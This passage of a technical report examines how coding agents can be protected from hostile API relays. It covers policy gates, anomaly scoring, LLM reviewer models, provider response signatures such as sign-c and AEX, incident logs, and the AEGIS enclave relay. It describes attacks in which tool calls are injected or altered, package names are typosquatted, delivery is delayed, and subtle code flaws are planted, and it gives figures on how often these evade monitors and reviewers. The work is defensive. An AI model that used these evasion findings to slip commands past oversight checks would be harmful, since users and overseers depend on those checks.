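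| Control | Plain injections caught | Dependency-targeted injections caught | Conditional injections caught | Honest calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | No figure | 1.0% |
| Anomaly scoring | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Anomaly scoring, less sensitive | 43.5% | Almost none | No figure | 1% |

A misspelt package name is hard to catch this way because the rest of the command is ordinary. There is no figure for how well the gate blocks conditional delivery, but it applies the same rules to every call, so it should block a delayed attack whenever it would have blocked the same command on the first call.

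### What the false alarms mean in practice

Most tool calls are honest even on a hostile relay that tampers selectively, so a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 calls are plain injections, and that the rates from the synthetic test apply:

| | Altered calls caught | Honest calls stopped or flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
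| Policy gate | 10 × 100% = 10 | 99,990 × 1.0% ≈ 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Anomaly scoring | 10 × 89.0% ≈ 9 | 99,990 × 6.7% ≈ 6,700 | About 1 in 750 |

A person reviewing 750 flagged calls to find one attack would probably stop reading carefully long before finding it. If the 10 altered calls were dependency swaps, scoring would catch only about 5 of them and still flag the same number of honest calls.

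The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the relay tampers. If it altered 1,000 of the 100,000 calls, the gate would stop all 1,000 and about 990 honest calls, so about half the alarms would be real.

False alarms are also easier to reduce with the gate than with scoring. When a developer adds a legitimate mirror to the list, the gate stops blocking downloads from it. The main way to reduce false alarms from scoring is to make it less sensitive, but then it misses more attacks. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using scoring to decide which calls a person should review first.

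### An allowlist against a wider range of attacks

The gate's perfect score came from attacks that all involved a domain or package name. Fu and colleagues tested a similar allowlist on their 400 malicious tool calls, which included many other kinds of attack. With Claude Code in its most permissive mode, the allowlist blocked 30.8 to 44.1 per cent of the 1,200 attacks at each level of disguise.

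Much of the difference arises because the allowlist checks domains and package names in shell commands, but 123 of the 400 malicious calls created or edited a file instead. A call that inserts a bug into a source file contains no domain or package name to check. Even if every call it blocked was a shell command, the allowlist stopped only about 44 to 64 per cent of the malicious shell commands. The others may have used only approved domains, or programs that were already on the machine.

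The allowlist also blocked 224 to 292 legitimate calls at each level, about one in every four or five runs. A developer who leaves an agent working overnight could come back to a stalled job and might be tempted to turn the allowlist off.

### Asking another model to review each call

A language model can judge a command's likely effect without a fixed list. The reviewer model that Fu and colleagues tested receives a short description of the task, the agent's recent tool calls and the pending call. It first gives a very short answer, strongly biased towards blocking. It then reconsiders any call it marked for blocking and checks for reasons to make an exception, but overriding a block requires the user's explicit confirmation.

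Unlike the agents' built-in reviewers, these had a direct connection to their providers, so the hostile relay couldn't change their verdicts. The table shows the share of malicious calls that each check blocked:

| Check | Whole response replaced | Call added to the response | Explanation rewritten | Response regenerated | Share of blocked calls that were honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 29.7–43.9% |
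| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21.1–25.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 14.9–20.4% |

In the best result, more than a third of the malicious calls still got through. All four reviewers did worse when the relay disguised the call instead of replacing the whole response. The allowlist doesn't read the model's explanation, but its results also varied between levels, so disguise may not explain the entire drop.

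Claude Code has separate tools for creating a file and editing an existing one, and edits never triggered a review in these experiments. The 49 malicious edits, about 12 per cent of the 400 calls, therefore went through no matter which model was reviewing. Anyone who installs a reviewer should check that it receives every type of call that can change something.

The choice of reviewer also affects how many legitimate calls are blocked. DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked 74 to 82 legitimate calls at each level of disguise, about one in every 15 runs. Kimi-2.7 Code blocked up to 582 per level, nearly one in every two runs, and at the two highest levels it blocked more legitimate calls than malicious ones.

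The figures in the table's last column would be much worse in normal use. Every run in the experiment contained an attack, so a large share of the blocked calls was bound to be malicious. On a relay that altered one call in 10,000, almost all the blocked calls would be unaltered, as in the gate example.

A separate reviewer also needs a connection that avoids the relay. Someone who uses a relay because the provider doesn't serve their country may not have such a connection. They could run a small model on their own machine as the reviewer, but Fu and colleagues didn't test this.

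### Altered code that looks normal

Content checks are weakest when the relay plants a subtle flaw in the software the agent is writing. Luo and colleagues ran several detectors on 353 altered solutions to APPS exercises and 58 altered Django fixes, allowing false alarms on 5 per cent of honest responses. The best detector was a perplexity filter, which uses a language model to measure how unlikely a piece of text is, and it caught 30 per cent of the altered APPS solutions and 9 per cent of the Django fixes.

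A classifier trained to recognise prompt injection caught 2 and 9 per cent. A filter on tool names and a set of rules written for Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for enforcing policies, both caught none. The altered code was valid and plausible, so these checks had little to detect. A policy gate would have the same problem if the planted line didn't mention a domain or a package.

More restrictive designs can make the agent much less useful. One example is CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection in which the model writes its plan as a program and separate software limits what the program may do. With Claude Opus 4.6 on AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of tampering from 74.6 per cent to about 15 per cent, but the agent completed only 37.9 per cent of the users' tasks, compared with 87.2 per cent with no defence and no attack. When Luo and colleagues adapted the relay to CaMeL's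 design, tampering succeeded in 50.1 per cent of cases.

### Enforcing the user's own restrictions

A client can be certain that a tool call is wrong if the call breaks a rule the client set. Wu and colleagues found that some relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools, and they recommend that the application itself reject such calls. To do this, the application can keep a copy of the permissions it sent and compare every response with them. It can then reject all tool calls if tools were disabled, and otherwise any call to a tool the request didn't offer.

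This check has no false alarms in the usual sense, because a call that breaks the user's rule shouldn't run even if the model really produced it. The user also doesn't need to find out whether the relay, the model or a format conversion caused the problem. The check won't catch an altered call to a permitted tool, so Wu and colleagues also advise inspecting the arguments, commands and destinations of every call.

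The same principle would fix Claude Code's plan mode, which failed in Fu and colleagues' tests because it relied on instructions to the model. If the software itself blocked file edits and state-changing commands in plan mode, a relay couldn't bypass the restriction by inserting a tool call.

### Limiting the damage from a call that gets through

Some altered calls will pass every check, so users also need to limit what those calls can do. A sandbox is the most useful measure because it doesn't depend on detecting the attack. *The Cost of Proxies* notes that Claude Code can use the operating system's isolation features (bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS) and that Codex supports sandboxed virtual machines.

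A well-configured sandbox can contain even a malicious installer that passed the gate because it came from an approved domain. Deleting the sandbox after the task removes any malicious package installed there.

The sandbox offers no protection once files leave it, so the developer should review the changes and any new dependencies before running the finished project on a normal machine. The developer should also choose the approved network addresses carefully, because a site that accepts uploads can receive stolen data.

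Asking the user to confirm a command can stop an altered one if the user reads it. People miss most dangerous commands when they have to approve a long series of them, so it makes sense to ask only about calls that the gate has blocked. In the earlier example, this would reduce the decisions from 100,000 to about 1,000. The prompt should show the complete command, since a hostile relay may have written the accompanying explanation. Crosley advises against running auto-approved sessions through a relay that the user doesn't control.

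None of these measures prevents a relay from copying secrets, so credentials still have to stay out of the agent's context. *The Cost of Proxies* lists places where credentials accumulate: shell startup files, package manager settings and the ".env" files in which many projects store passwords. It recommends moving them into a secrets manager like the vault described earlier.

### Using a log after an incident

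An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. If a relay turns out to be hostile, the user can search the log for sessions that went through it, though the log can't stop an attack. Liu and colleagues measured about 1.26 KB per entry, so a log of 100,000 calls would take up about 126 MB.

Complete records of a coding agent's work would be much larger. In Fu and colleagues' simplest attack, Claude Code used an average of 42,700 tokens per turn, or roughly 170 KB of text. At that size, 100,000 turns would need about 17 GB, which is still manageable. Most of each request repeats the earlier conversation, so the software could save space by storing only the new part.

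The log should be kept on a separate machine where neither the relay nor the agent can change it, because an altered command could delete or rewrite a log on the same computer. Crosley also recommends removing secrets from requests before storing them. The software can replace each secret with a label, such as "AWS key for the test account", so that the log still shows which credentials the relay received. Coding agents often keep their own session records, but these may contain passwords in full, and the agent can usually access them.

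Suppose a relay's operator announces that an intruder controlled the service from 3 to 9 June. A company with a good log could respond in three steps:

1. It searches for the relay's address between those dates, which gives a list of affected sessions, projects and machines.
2. It collects the labels of all credentials that appeared in those sessions and replaces every one, without waiting for signs of misuse.
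3. It reads the tool calls that the agents ran, looking for unfamiliar packages, download addresses and file changes. Anomaly scores can help decide which calls to read first. Machines that ran a suspicious command need rebuilding, and the code written in those sessions needs a security review.

If nobody knows when the intrusion began, the search should go back to the first day the company used the relay. Without a log, the company would have to assume that every credential and project that might have been exposed was exposed.

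The log contains the response that the client received, so the log alone can't show whether someone had altered that response. An honest operator who has kept copies of its supplier's responses can compare the tool calls in them with those in the customer's log. If they differ, the change happened at the operator's relay or between it and the customer. If they match, any tampering must have happened before the response reached the operator, who should then question its supplier.

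## Provider signatures on responses

If the provider signed every response, the customer's own software could detect a change before running a tool call, no matter how many relays the response had passed through. A log can reveal tampering only afterwards, and only with the relay operator's help.

Email already has such a system, called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sender's mail server signs the message and selected headers with a private key that only it holds. The sender's domain publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to create one. Mail servers along the route can read the message and pass it on. The recipient's server then checks the signature, and the check fails if anyone has changed the signed parts.

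Liu and colleagues propose the same arrangement for tool calls. The provider would sign the call, relays would pass the signature along, and the agent would check it before running anything.

### What the signature has to cover

According to Crosley, the proposed signature covers five items, including a nonce, a random value that the client creates for a single request.

| Signed item | What a relay could do if the signature left it out |
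|---|---|
| Model identifier | Answer with a cheaper model and write the expensive model's name on the response |
| Tool name | Turn a call that reads a file into one that deletes it |
| Arguments | Change the package that a command installs |
| Finish reason (why the model stopped) | Make the agent continue after the model had finished |
| Nonce | Replay a command that the provider really signed, but for an earlier request |

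These five items don't include the customer's request. A relay could replace the request with its own text, forward it with the customer's nonce, and return the model's genuine answer. The signature would be valid even though the model had answered a different request.

*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) closes this gap by adding a hash of the request to the signed fields. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. If the hash doesn't match, the client warns the user but can still accept the response, because honest relays often add instructions or tool definitions to requests.

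Signing the model's name also helps against model substitution, where a customer asks for model X and the relay sends the request to the cheaper model Y. Flores points out that the relay can remove the signature, try to forge one, or pass on a genuine signature that names Y. A customer who knows that the provider always signs can detect all three. The signed name has to identify an exact version, because a provider may use one general name for several versions.

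### How sign-c works

Luo and colleagues built a working system called sign-c. It adds a verifier on the user's machine and a signer in front of the model, and the agent and the model's API stay as they are. (The paper calls these parts the "shim" and the "gateway".) A request passes through the system like this:

1. The agent sends its request to the local verifier, which signs it and forwards it to the relay.
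2. The relay reads the fields it needs for routing and sends the request on.
3. The signer at the provider's end checks the verifier's signature. If someone has changed the signed part of the request, the signer rejects it.
4. The model answers. The signer converts the tool calls to a standard layout, called the canonical form, and signs a short record that ties them to the request.
5. The verifier calculates the same record from the response it received. It passes the tool calls to the agent only if the two records match and the signature is valid.

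The signed record is

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(*κ*(*q*)), *H*(*κ*(*c*))⟩

where *s* identifies the session, *t* is the turn, *q* is the request and *c* is the part of the response that the agent executes. The function *κ* produces the canonical form and *H* is a hash function. If a relay changes *c*, the last hash changes, and the relay doesn't have the key to sign a new record. The session and turn take the place of the nonce, so a response from turn 3 fails if a relay replays it at turn 9.

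The verifier checks each response against a particular key, and a response from a model with a different key fails. The record doesn't contain the name of the model that answered, so this check may not detect a cheaper model from the same provider if the provider uses one key for all its models. The signed request would have to include the model's name to rule that out.

sign-c also leaves the explanatory text unsigned. A relay could still change installation instructions that a developer copies into a terminal by hand. Some agents execute code that the model writes in its ordinary text, and for those Luo and colleagues would extend the canonical form to cover the code.

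### Reordered fields and changed arguments

Relays often take a response apart and reassemble it, which can change the field order or spacing but not the meaning. A signature over the exact bytes would then fail even though no one had tampered with the response. The canonical form avoids this by keeping only the parts that affect execution: the tool calls in their original order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the finish reason.

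Suppose the model returns this tool call (the finish reason is omitted here):

`{"id": "call_7", "name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "pip install requests", "timeout": 60}}`

An honest relay delivers the same call with its fields in a different order:

`{"name":"shell","arguments":{"timeout":60,"command":"pip install requests"},"id":"call_7"}`

For illustration, let the canonical form put field names in alphabetical order and remove the spaces between fields. Both versions become

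`{"arguments":{"command":"pip install requests","timeout":60},"id":"call_7","name":"shell"}`

The text is identical, so the hash is identical and the signature verifies. If a hostile relay changes the package name, the canonical form becomes

`{"arguments":{"command":"pip install reqeusts","timeout":60},"id":"call_7","name":"shell"}`

Two letters differ, so the hash doesn't match the one in the signed record, and the verifier discards the call. Spaces inside the command stay because they are part of its value. The tool calls also stay in order, because running a backup after a deletion is different from running it before.

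Flores rejects canonical forms for unstreamed responses and signs the exact bytes, apart from any compression, because two programs might canonicalise the same response differently and a valid signature would then fail verification. Luo and colleagues tested the alternatives on 439 pairs of original and altered APPS responses. With a byte-level signature, honest responses failed verification whenever a relay reordered a field. With a signature that included the explanatory text, every reformatted response failed. A canonical form is therefore more practical for relays as they work today, but every signer and verifier has to apply exactly the same rules.

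### When the signature is missing

A relay that can't forge a provider's signature can delete it, and the deletion may go undetected if the client isn't set up to expect a signature. Email has the same problem, and its solution is DMARC, which lets a domain's owner publish a policy for how recipients should treat messages that fail authentication.

In sign-c, the verifier has a list of the providers that sign, and their keys, before any traffic arrives. It rejects a response from one of these providers if the signature is missing, invalid or made with another key. A relay can still drop the response, but then the user sees an outage.

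The verifier must get the provider's public keys from somewhere the relay doesn't control. Luo and colleagues suggest fetching them directly from the provider's domain. If all traffic must go through the relay, the keys can come with the verifier's installation package. This fails if the user downloads the package from the relay's operator, who could replace the keys, so the package needs its own trustworthy signature.

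In Flores's design, a separate organisation called a registrar publishes a signed list of providers, their keys and their signing policies. Each provider also publishes a hash of its keys in its own domain's records. An attacker would need to control both the registrar's signing key and the provider's domain to add a false key undetected. The client looks up the provider it meant to contact and ignores any other provider named in the response. Otherwise, a relay could substitute a response from a different registered provider, and the signature would still verify.

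### What the tests of sign-c showed

sign-c rejected all of the altered responses in Luo and colleagues' tests. These included the altered APPS and Django code that content detectors had mostly missed. On AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6, no tampering succeeded, and the agent completed 80.9 per cent of the users' tasks, about six percentage points fewer than when there was no attack. Some loss is to be expected, because an agent can't act on a response that the verifier has discarded.

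The verifier accepted the unaltered versions of the coding responses and all 694 honest responses in a separate AgentDojo test. If the 694 responses were independent, the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as 0.43 per cent, or about one in 230. A coding agent can make 230 requests in a day, so a larger test would be useful.

The honest responses had only had their fields reordered and their spacing altered, all on one relay program, new-api. Luo and colleagues did not test streaming, where responses arrive in small pieces, or relays that translate between providers' formats. Both are common, so the result doesn't show that sign-c would accept every honest response in normal use.

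The added delay was very small. Signing, verification and the optional encryption took a median of 2.97 milliseconds, while the model took a median of 17,796 milliseconds to respond:

2.97 / 17,796 ≈ 0.000167, or 0.0167 per cent

The percentage is so low partly because the model was slow. If a response took one second, the same work would add about 0.3 per cent, which a user still wouldn't notice. The researchers measured these times with a signer they ran on their own new-api relay. They expect a provider's signer to do the same work, but no provider took part in the test.

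### Streaming and declared changes in AEX

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, published in March, presents a design that does handle streaming. AEX adds a signed object to the provider's normal response. For a streamed response, it links the pieces, called chunks, in a chain of hashes:

*chain*ᵢ = *H*(*chain*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *H*(*i* ∥ *chunk*ᵢ))

The symbol ∥ joins two values. The chain's starting value comes from the request, and the final value goes into the signature. If a relay edits, removes, adds or reorders a chunk, the final value changes. If the stream ends early, the final signature is missing. The provider can also sign checkpoints during the stream, so a client whose connection fails can still verify the text up to the last checkpoint it received. An agent should still wait for the end of the stream before running a tool call, because the call's arguments may be spread over several chunks.

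AEX also lets honest relays make changes if they declare them. Suppose a company's gateway adds a safety instruction to each request. The gateway signs a receipt containing the hashes of the request before and after the change. The provider includes this receipt in its signed response, and the client checks that the receipt links the request it sent to the one the provider answered. With several relays, the "before" hash in each receipt must match the "after" hash in the previous one.

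Relays can sign similar receipts for changes to the response, such as removing confidential text or combining the chunks into one message. The client then can't verify any of the response until all of it has arrived, because the checkpoints for the original stream don't match the changed one.

A client that accepts receipts for changed responses has to partly trust the relay again, which signatures were meant to make unnecessary. A receipt shows which relay made a change, but the client may never see the original, and Guan notes that AEX doesn't prove the change was correct or reasonable. An intruder who took over the company's gateway could replace a tool call and sign a valid receipt for the change. An agent that runs commands should therefore refuse responses with such receipts, even if it accepts declared changes to requests.

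A client can mark AEX as required, and a service that can't provide a signature should return an error. The client also has to reject unsigned responses itself, because a hostile relay could remove both the mark and the signature.

Guan tested AEX on a single computer with a simulated provider and two relays. All 60 automated tests passed, and checking a response took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. The tests show that the protocol can work, but they didn't use a real model or provider.

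### Signing the route inside a relay

Both sign-c and AEX depend mainly on the provider. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) moves the signing into the relay, so the provider doesn't have to do anything. A small program in the relay decrypts requests, contacts the provider and signs a record of what happened. It runs in a protected area of the processor that the relay's operator can't read or change.

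Before sending a request, the client sets conditions, which might require the relay to try provider A first and use provider B only if A times out. If the relay goes straight to B to save money, the client rejects the record, even though B was on the approved list. The conditions can also fix the provider's address, the maximum number of attempts and the price per token.

At the end, the program signs a record containing the list of attempts, the token counts the provider reported, the expected charge and a hash of the complete response. The client checks this record against its conditions and the text it received. An agent should wait for the record before doing anything irreversible.

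In a test on one machine, without the protected hardware, the design added 0.442 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile response time when requests came one at a time. Its peak capacity was 78.9 per cent of an ordinary relay's. Wang and Tian also sent 30 requests to GPT-5.5 through a version running on Amazon's protected hardware, and the client accepted all 30 records.

The record covers only the connection between the relay and the next server. If the approved address belongs to another reseller, the record can't show what that reseller did with the request.

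| Design | What it signs | Who must cooperate | Whom the client must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign-c (Luo and colleagues) | Tool calls, finish reason, request, session and turn | The provider and the user | The provider's signer and the source of the verifier |
| Provenance seal (Flores) | Response content, model, provider, request, client's random value and time | The provider, a registrar and the user | The provider and the registrar |
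| AEX (Guan) | Complete response, request and declared changes | The provider or another signer, the user, and any relay that makes changes | Every signer the client accepts |
| Gateway-path provenance (Wang and Tian) | Request, route, reported usage, expected charge and complete response | The relay's operator and the user | The program in the relay, the hardware protecting it, and the provider |

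A provider's signature better protects someone who buys access from an anonymous reseller, because it doesn't depend on the reseller's equipment or on how many relays are in the chain. Wang and Tian's design is more useful to a relay operator that wants to prove its honesty before any provider starts signing responses.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A provider's signature on a response does not prevent a relay from stealing secrets. The relay can copy a password from the request and forward everything unchanged, and every signature will still be valid.

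Signatures also can't prove that a bill is correct. sign-c doesn't sign the token counts. AEX covers them when they are part of the response, which would stop a relay from inflating the provider's figure. But a relay can add thousands of tokens of hidden instructions to the request, and the provider will count those tokens and sign the total. The customer would need the signed request to discover the addition. Wang and Tian's record also calculates the expected charge, but it relies on the provider's count and can't show how much money the relay took.

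A provider's signature shows where a response came from but doesn't show that it is safe. The provider will sign a harmful command that the model issues by mistake or because a web page tricked it, so users still need a policy gate and a sandbox.

The provider could also sign a false statement, for example by naming a model it didn't run. Flores notes that the signature would be valid, but the customer would have lasting evidence of the false claim.

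### Why encrypting the body causes problems

Encryption could stop a relay from copying secrets. In sign-c's optional version, the local verifier encrypts the message body, and only the signer at the provider's end can decrypt it. The model's name stays readable so that the relay can route the request.

Even with the name readable, a relay that can't read the body loses several of its functions:

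- It can't translate a request from one provider's format to another's.
- It can't switch to a second provider during an outage, because only the original provider can decrypt the request. The client would have to encrypt it again.
- It can't add instructions, filter harmful content or remove confidential data.
- It can't save an answer and reuse it when someone asks the same question, because the encrypted requests look different.
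- It can't count tokens for billing unless the provider leaves the totals readable.

A company that runs a gateway to keep customer data out of prompts could no longer use it for that purpose. A reseller's customer may need only a connection to one provider, so they would lose much less, and they would gain protection from a reseller they have little reason to trust.

Signing also limits how relays can reuse saved answers, though this is a smaller problem. In Flores's design, a relay must not give one client's signed response to another, because the second client would reject a response containing the first client's random value.

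### Whether anyone has shipped it

No major provider appears to have shipped signed responses by early December 2026. Liu and colleagues knew of none in April, and Crosley described the feature as missing on 2 October. Luo and colleagues reported the problem to new-api's developers and to agent vendors, including Anthropic, and proposed a fix.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't sign messages either. MCP connects an agent to its tools, so signatures there would protect the tools' results but would not reveal a relay's changes to the model's response. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major and twelve minor changes in the July revision, none of which adds message signing. Two months earlier, the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), had warned that the specification lacked important security protections and left many decisions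 to developers.

Signing may not come to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) soon. An earlier 2026 roadmap put deeper security work "on the horizon", outside the project's top four priorities. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) made agent identity a priority. Identity helps show who is communicating, but it doesn't by itself protect each message. MCP's maintainers also say they have little time to review proposals and put those in priority areas first.

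Others have proposed signatures outside the core protocol. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) describes a layer that would wrap each MCP message in a signed envelope. *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026) reports that its signed tool calls were already in production use in June, though it doesn't come from a major provider. These drafts, like Flores's, are individual submissions to the IETF, which anyone can make, so none of them is an agreed standard.

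Several technical obstacles remain. HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing web traffic, doesn't suit streamed answers. A signature over the whole answer can't exist until the answer is complete, so the standard would put it in a trailer, a field sent after the content, and many programs can't read trailers reliably. Flores instead puts the signature in the last part of the stream. Each provider would also have to define which parts of its stream the signature covers, and a change in the response format could break verification. Guan says AEX still needs a public verification library and shared test cases to make sure programs in different languages agree.

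Providers have mixed incentives to sign responses. Luo and colleagues argue that a provider can start alone, with one key pair and one signature per response, and that its users benefit as soon as they install the verifier. A provider could also show that a bad answer sold under its name was not its own. But customers could use the same signatures as evidence against the provider. Providers may also see little benefit in making unauthorised resellers safer to use, especially in countries they don't serve, though none has publicly given this as a reason for not signing.

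To make adoption easier, Luo and colleagues suggest that providers put the signature in a single response header, which older software would ignore. As they describe it, the signature would cover only the hash of the canonical tool calls. It would also need to cover the request and a fresh value from the client, or a relay could attach an old signed command to a new conversation.

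## Relays sealed in attested hardware

Encrypting each request all the way to the provider would stop a relay from copying secrets, but the provider would have to support it. A relay operator can offer similar protection without the provider's help by running the traffic-reading part of the relay in an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's administrator can't read or change.

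The client needs to verify which program is in the enclave. When the enclave starts, the platform calculates a measurement, a hash of the exact program loaded. In remote attestation, the platform signs a document containing this measurement with a key that traces back to the platform's maker. The client checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value.

A hostile operator could still show the client a genuine document from one enclave while reading the client's traffic elsewhere. To prevent this, the client sends a nonce, and the signed document must contain both that nonce and a hash of the current connection's certificate.

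### One request through AEGIS

Xie and colleagues built a relay of this kind, called AEGIS, on AWS's Nitro Enclaves service. The user's agent connects to a small verifier on the user's own machine (the "sidecar" in the paper), and a request then travels as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to the enclave and receives the signed document. It checks the signature, measurement, nonce and certificate, and confirms that the enclave is not in debugging mode. If any check fails, it sends nothing further.
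2. The verifier sends the request over a TLS connection that ends inside the enclave. The operator's machine carries this traffic but sees only ciphertext.
3. The enclave passes the customer's relay key and a few labels, such as the model's name, to the operator's machine. The operator's software checks the key, chooses a provider account, and returns that account's credential and the name of a destination.
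4. The enclave looks up the destination in a table of provider addresses built into its program. If the name is missing, the request fails. Otherwise, the enclave connects to the provider, checks its certificate and sends the body of the request unchanged.
5. The enclave returns the response byte by byte as it arrives, and marks it complete only if the provider did.
6. The enclave reports the token counts, the status and the time taken to the operator's machine, which uses them for billing.

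The provider receives an ordinary request and doesn't have to change anything. The operator can't add a destination without changing the measurement, because the table of destinations is part of the measured program.

### Why one change blocks all four attacks

All four attack classes need plaintext, which the operator no longer has. Without it, the operator can't change a command, change a package name or copy a password, so a trigger would have no attack to activate.

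The same limits apply to an intruder who takes over the operator's machine and to a poisoned release of the software that runs there. Neither could read or rewrite the conversations, but either could block requests and steal the provider credentials and customers' relay keys, which AEGIS leaves on that machine.

AEGIS protects each piece of a streamed response as it arrives, so an agent that acts on an early piece is safe from tampering by the operator. A signature over the whole response can't protect that agent, because it arrives after the agent has acted.

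### What the operator still learns

The operator still sees a good deal of information about each request:

- which customer sent it, and which account and provider handled it
- the sizes of the request and response, and the number of tokens
- when each part of the response arrived
- whether the request finished, failed or needed another attempt

The sizes and timing of encrypted messages can reveal some of their text. Xie and colleagues cite an attack that infers the sequence of token lengths in an encrypted stream and reconstructs text from it. A relay operator is well placed to do this because all the traffic passes through their machine and they can use their own accounts to generate training examples for the attack. The enclave could pad every piece to the same size, and the operator couldn't turn the padding off without changing the measurement, but the prototype doesn't include padding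 yet.

### How the researchers tested it

Xie and colleagues ran the four attacks on an ordinary relay, where all of them worked, and on AEGIS, which blocked them all. They also tried to send requests to unapproved addresses and to swap the enclave's certificate after the verifier had checked it, but both attempts failed. A recording of the traffic on the operator's machine during a live response contained only ciphertext. The researchers assumed the enclave hardware was sound and did not attack it in these tests.

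The added delay was small for short requests:

| Measurement | Median added time |
|---|---|
| Small request through AEGIS | 5.7 ms |
| Same relay code without an enclave | 3.7 ms |
| 1 MB request through AEGIS | 52 ms |
| 4 MB request through AEGIS | 183 ms |

Opening each attested session took another 12 ms. The researchers sent 100 requests through AEGIS to each of three real services (OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google's Gemini), and all 300 succeeded.

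The researchers checked the protocol's design with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. In the model, the attacker controls every network connection and can obtain a genuine attestation for any program except the approved one. ProVerif proved that, in this model, the verifier never releases a request before its checks succeed and no request reaches a destination outside the table. The researchers then removed six protections from the model one at a time, and each removal made at least one proof fail.

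The proofs cover the order of the steps and the links between them. They assume perfect encryption and sound hardware, and they leave out sizes and timing. They also assume that the enclave's program forwards every byte unchanged, which is supported by tests and by reading the code.

### A measurement does not show that the code is good

Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to find out what that program does. The platform will sign the measurement of a program that copies every password it handles, just as it would any other.

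This problem has already occurred in a commercial service. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests attested AI services daily, found that models from the company Phala on the RedPill gateway ran on a development version of the system software, with a startup script that let the operator log in to the protected machine. The hardware's measurements included the script, so the attestation was valid despite the operator's access.

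Xie and colleagues propose a procedure called ARPA to connect the measurement to code that someone has read. The operator first signs a record of the source code, the build instructions and the expected measurement, and publishes it in a public log that accepts only new entries. The client then takes four steps:

1. Audit: the client, or a coding agent working for the client, reads the source code and checks that it only forwards traffic.
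2. Reproduce: the client builds the program from that source and confirms that the result has the published measurement. This requires a build that always turns the same source into an identical file.
3. Pin: the client checks that the release is in the public log and stores its measurement. The log prevents the operator from giving one customer a special version that nobody else can see.
4. Attest: at the start of each session, the verifier compares the running enclave with the stored measurement.

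The audit is the hardest step to get right, and AEGIS makes it easier by keeping the trusted relay code to 851 lines in five files. A broader count gives 1,236 lines for AEGIS and 10,434 for a comparable gateway from OpenGradient.

To see whether ordinary coding agents could do the audit, the researchers planted ten violations in a minimal version of the code. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. One of the two that Codex missed would have let the operator control the model name inside the request and so substitute a different model.

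Ten cases are too few to establish a detection rate. Even if the agents caught all ten flaws, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would extend down to 69 per cent. A malicious author would also try to disguise a flaw, and could test the disguise by running the same coding agents on the code before publishing it. Xie and colleagues treat the pilot as a sign that agents can review a small relay, not as proof that an audit would be complete.

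Besides the 851 lines of relay code, the enclave contains a networking toolkit and a base system. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, advises developers to treat the compromise of any component as a compromise of the whole enclave. A malicious version of the toolkit could therefore read every request, and an audit of the relay code would not find it. AEGIS pins these shared components to specific versions, and the researchers expect the wider community to audit them.

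### A faulty or malicious verifier

The verifier handles every request before encryption, so a malicious verifier could do anything a hostile relay can. As with sign-c's verifier, customers shouldn't simply trust a copy from the relay's operator. They need to check it as carefully as the enclave's program.

A verifier written in good faith can also fail because of careless programming. According to *Is private inference real yet?*, Phala's verifier read signed statements from NVIDIA and from Intel's attestation service without checking the signatures, so it could have accepted a forged statement.

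Developers also make mistakes when linking an attestation to the right connection. Sardar (2026) reported a high-severity flaw, CVE-2026-33697, in all implementations that perform attestation during the TLS handshake, the exchange that opens a connection. The flaw had remained after an extensive audit by Trail of Bits. AEGIS's verifier accepts only the certificate named in the attestation. When the researchers tried to swap the certificate, the attempt failed before the replacement server had handled any request.

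### Updates

Most updates to an AEGIS relay don't affect the client, because accounts, scheduling and billing are outside the enclave. But a change to the relay code produces a new measurement, which the client must approve before the verifier will connect.

A client that doesn't want to rebuild every version can accept any measurement signed with a key it already trusts, but this wouldn't keep out a poisoned release like LiteLLM 1.107.0, which the project's own pipeline signed. The public log would preserve evidence of such a version but wouldn't stop the first requests from reaching it.

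### Functions that need to change the content

AEGIS forwards everything unchanged, so it can't translate between providers' formats, filter harmful text or remove personal data. It keeps more functions than a relay that carries only encrypted bodies, because the enclave can still read token counts for billing and try another account if one fails before the response begins.

An operator could put translation or filtering inside the enclave, but the client would then have more code to audit. Attestation alone would no longer show that a tool call had arrived unchanged, only that the approved program had processed it. The client would also have to check that the program's changes were correct.

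### Relay chains

AEGIS protects a request only until it reaches the next server. One of the three destinations in the tests was OpenRouter, itself a relay.

Customers can see where the relay sends their requests, because its published source code lists the approved addresses. The operator therefore can't secretly switch to a cheap reseller unless someone obtains a fraudulent certificate for an approved address. If the next relay also runs in an enclave, the first could require an attestation from it before forwarding requests. Xie and colleagues suggest this, but their prototype doesn't include it.

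### Attested gateways already on offer

OpenGradient and Phala both sell access through attested gateways. OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* describes a service that, like AEGIS, runs on AWS Nitro and connects to ordinary providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

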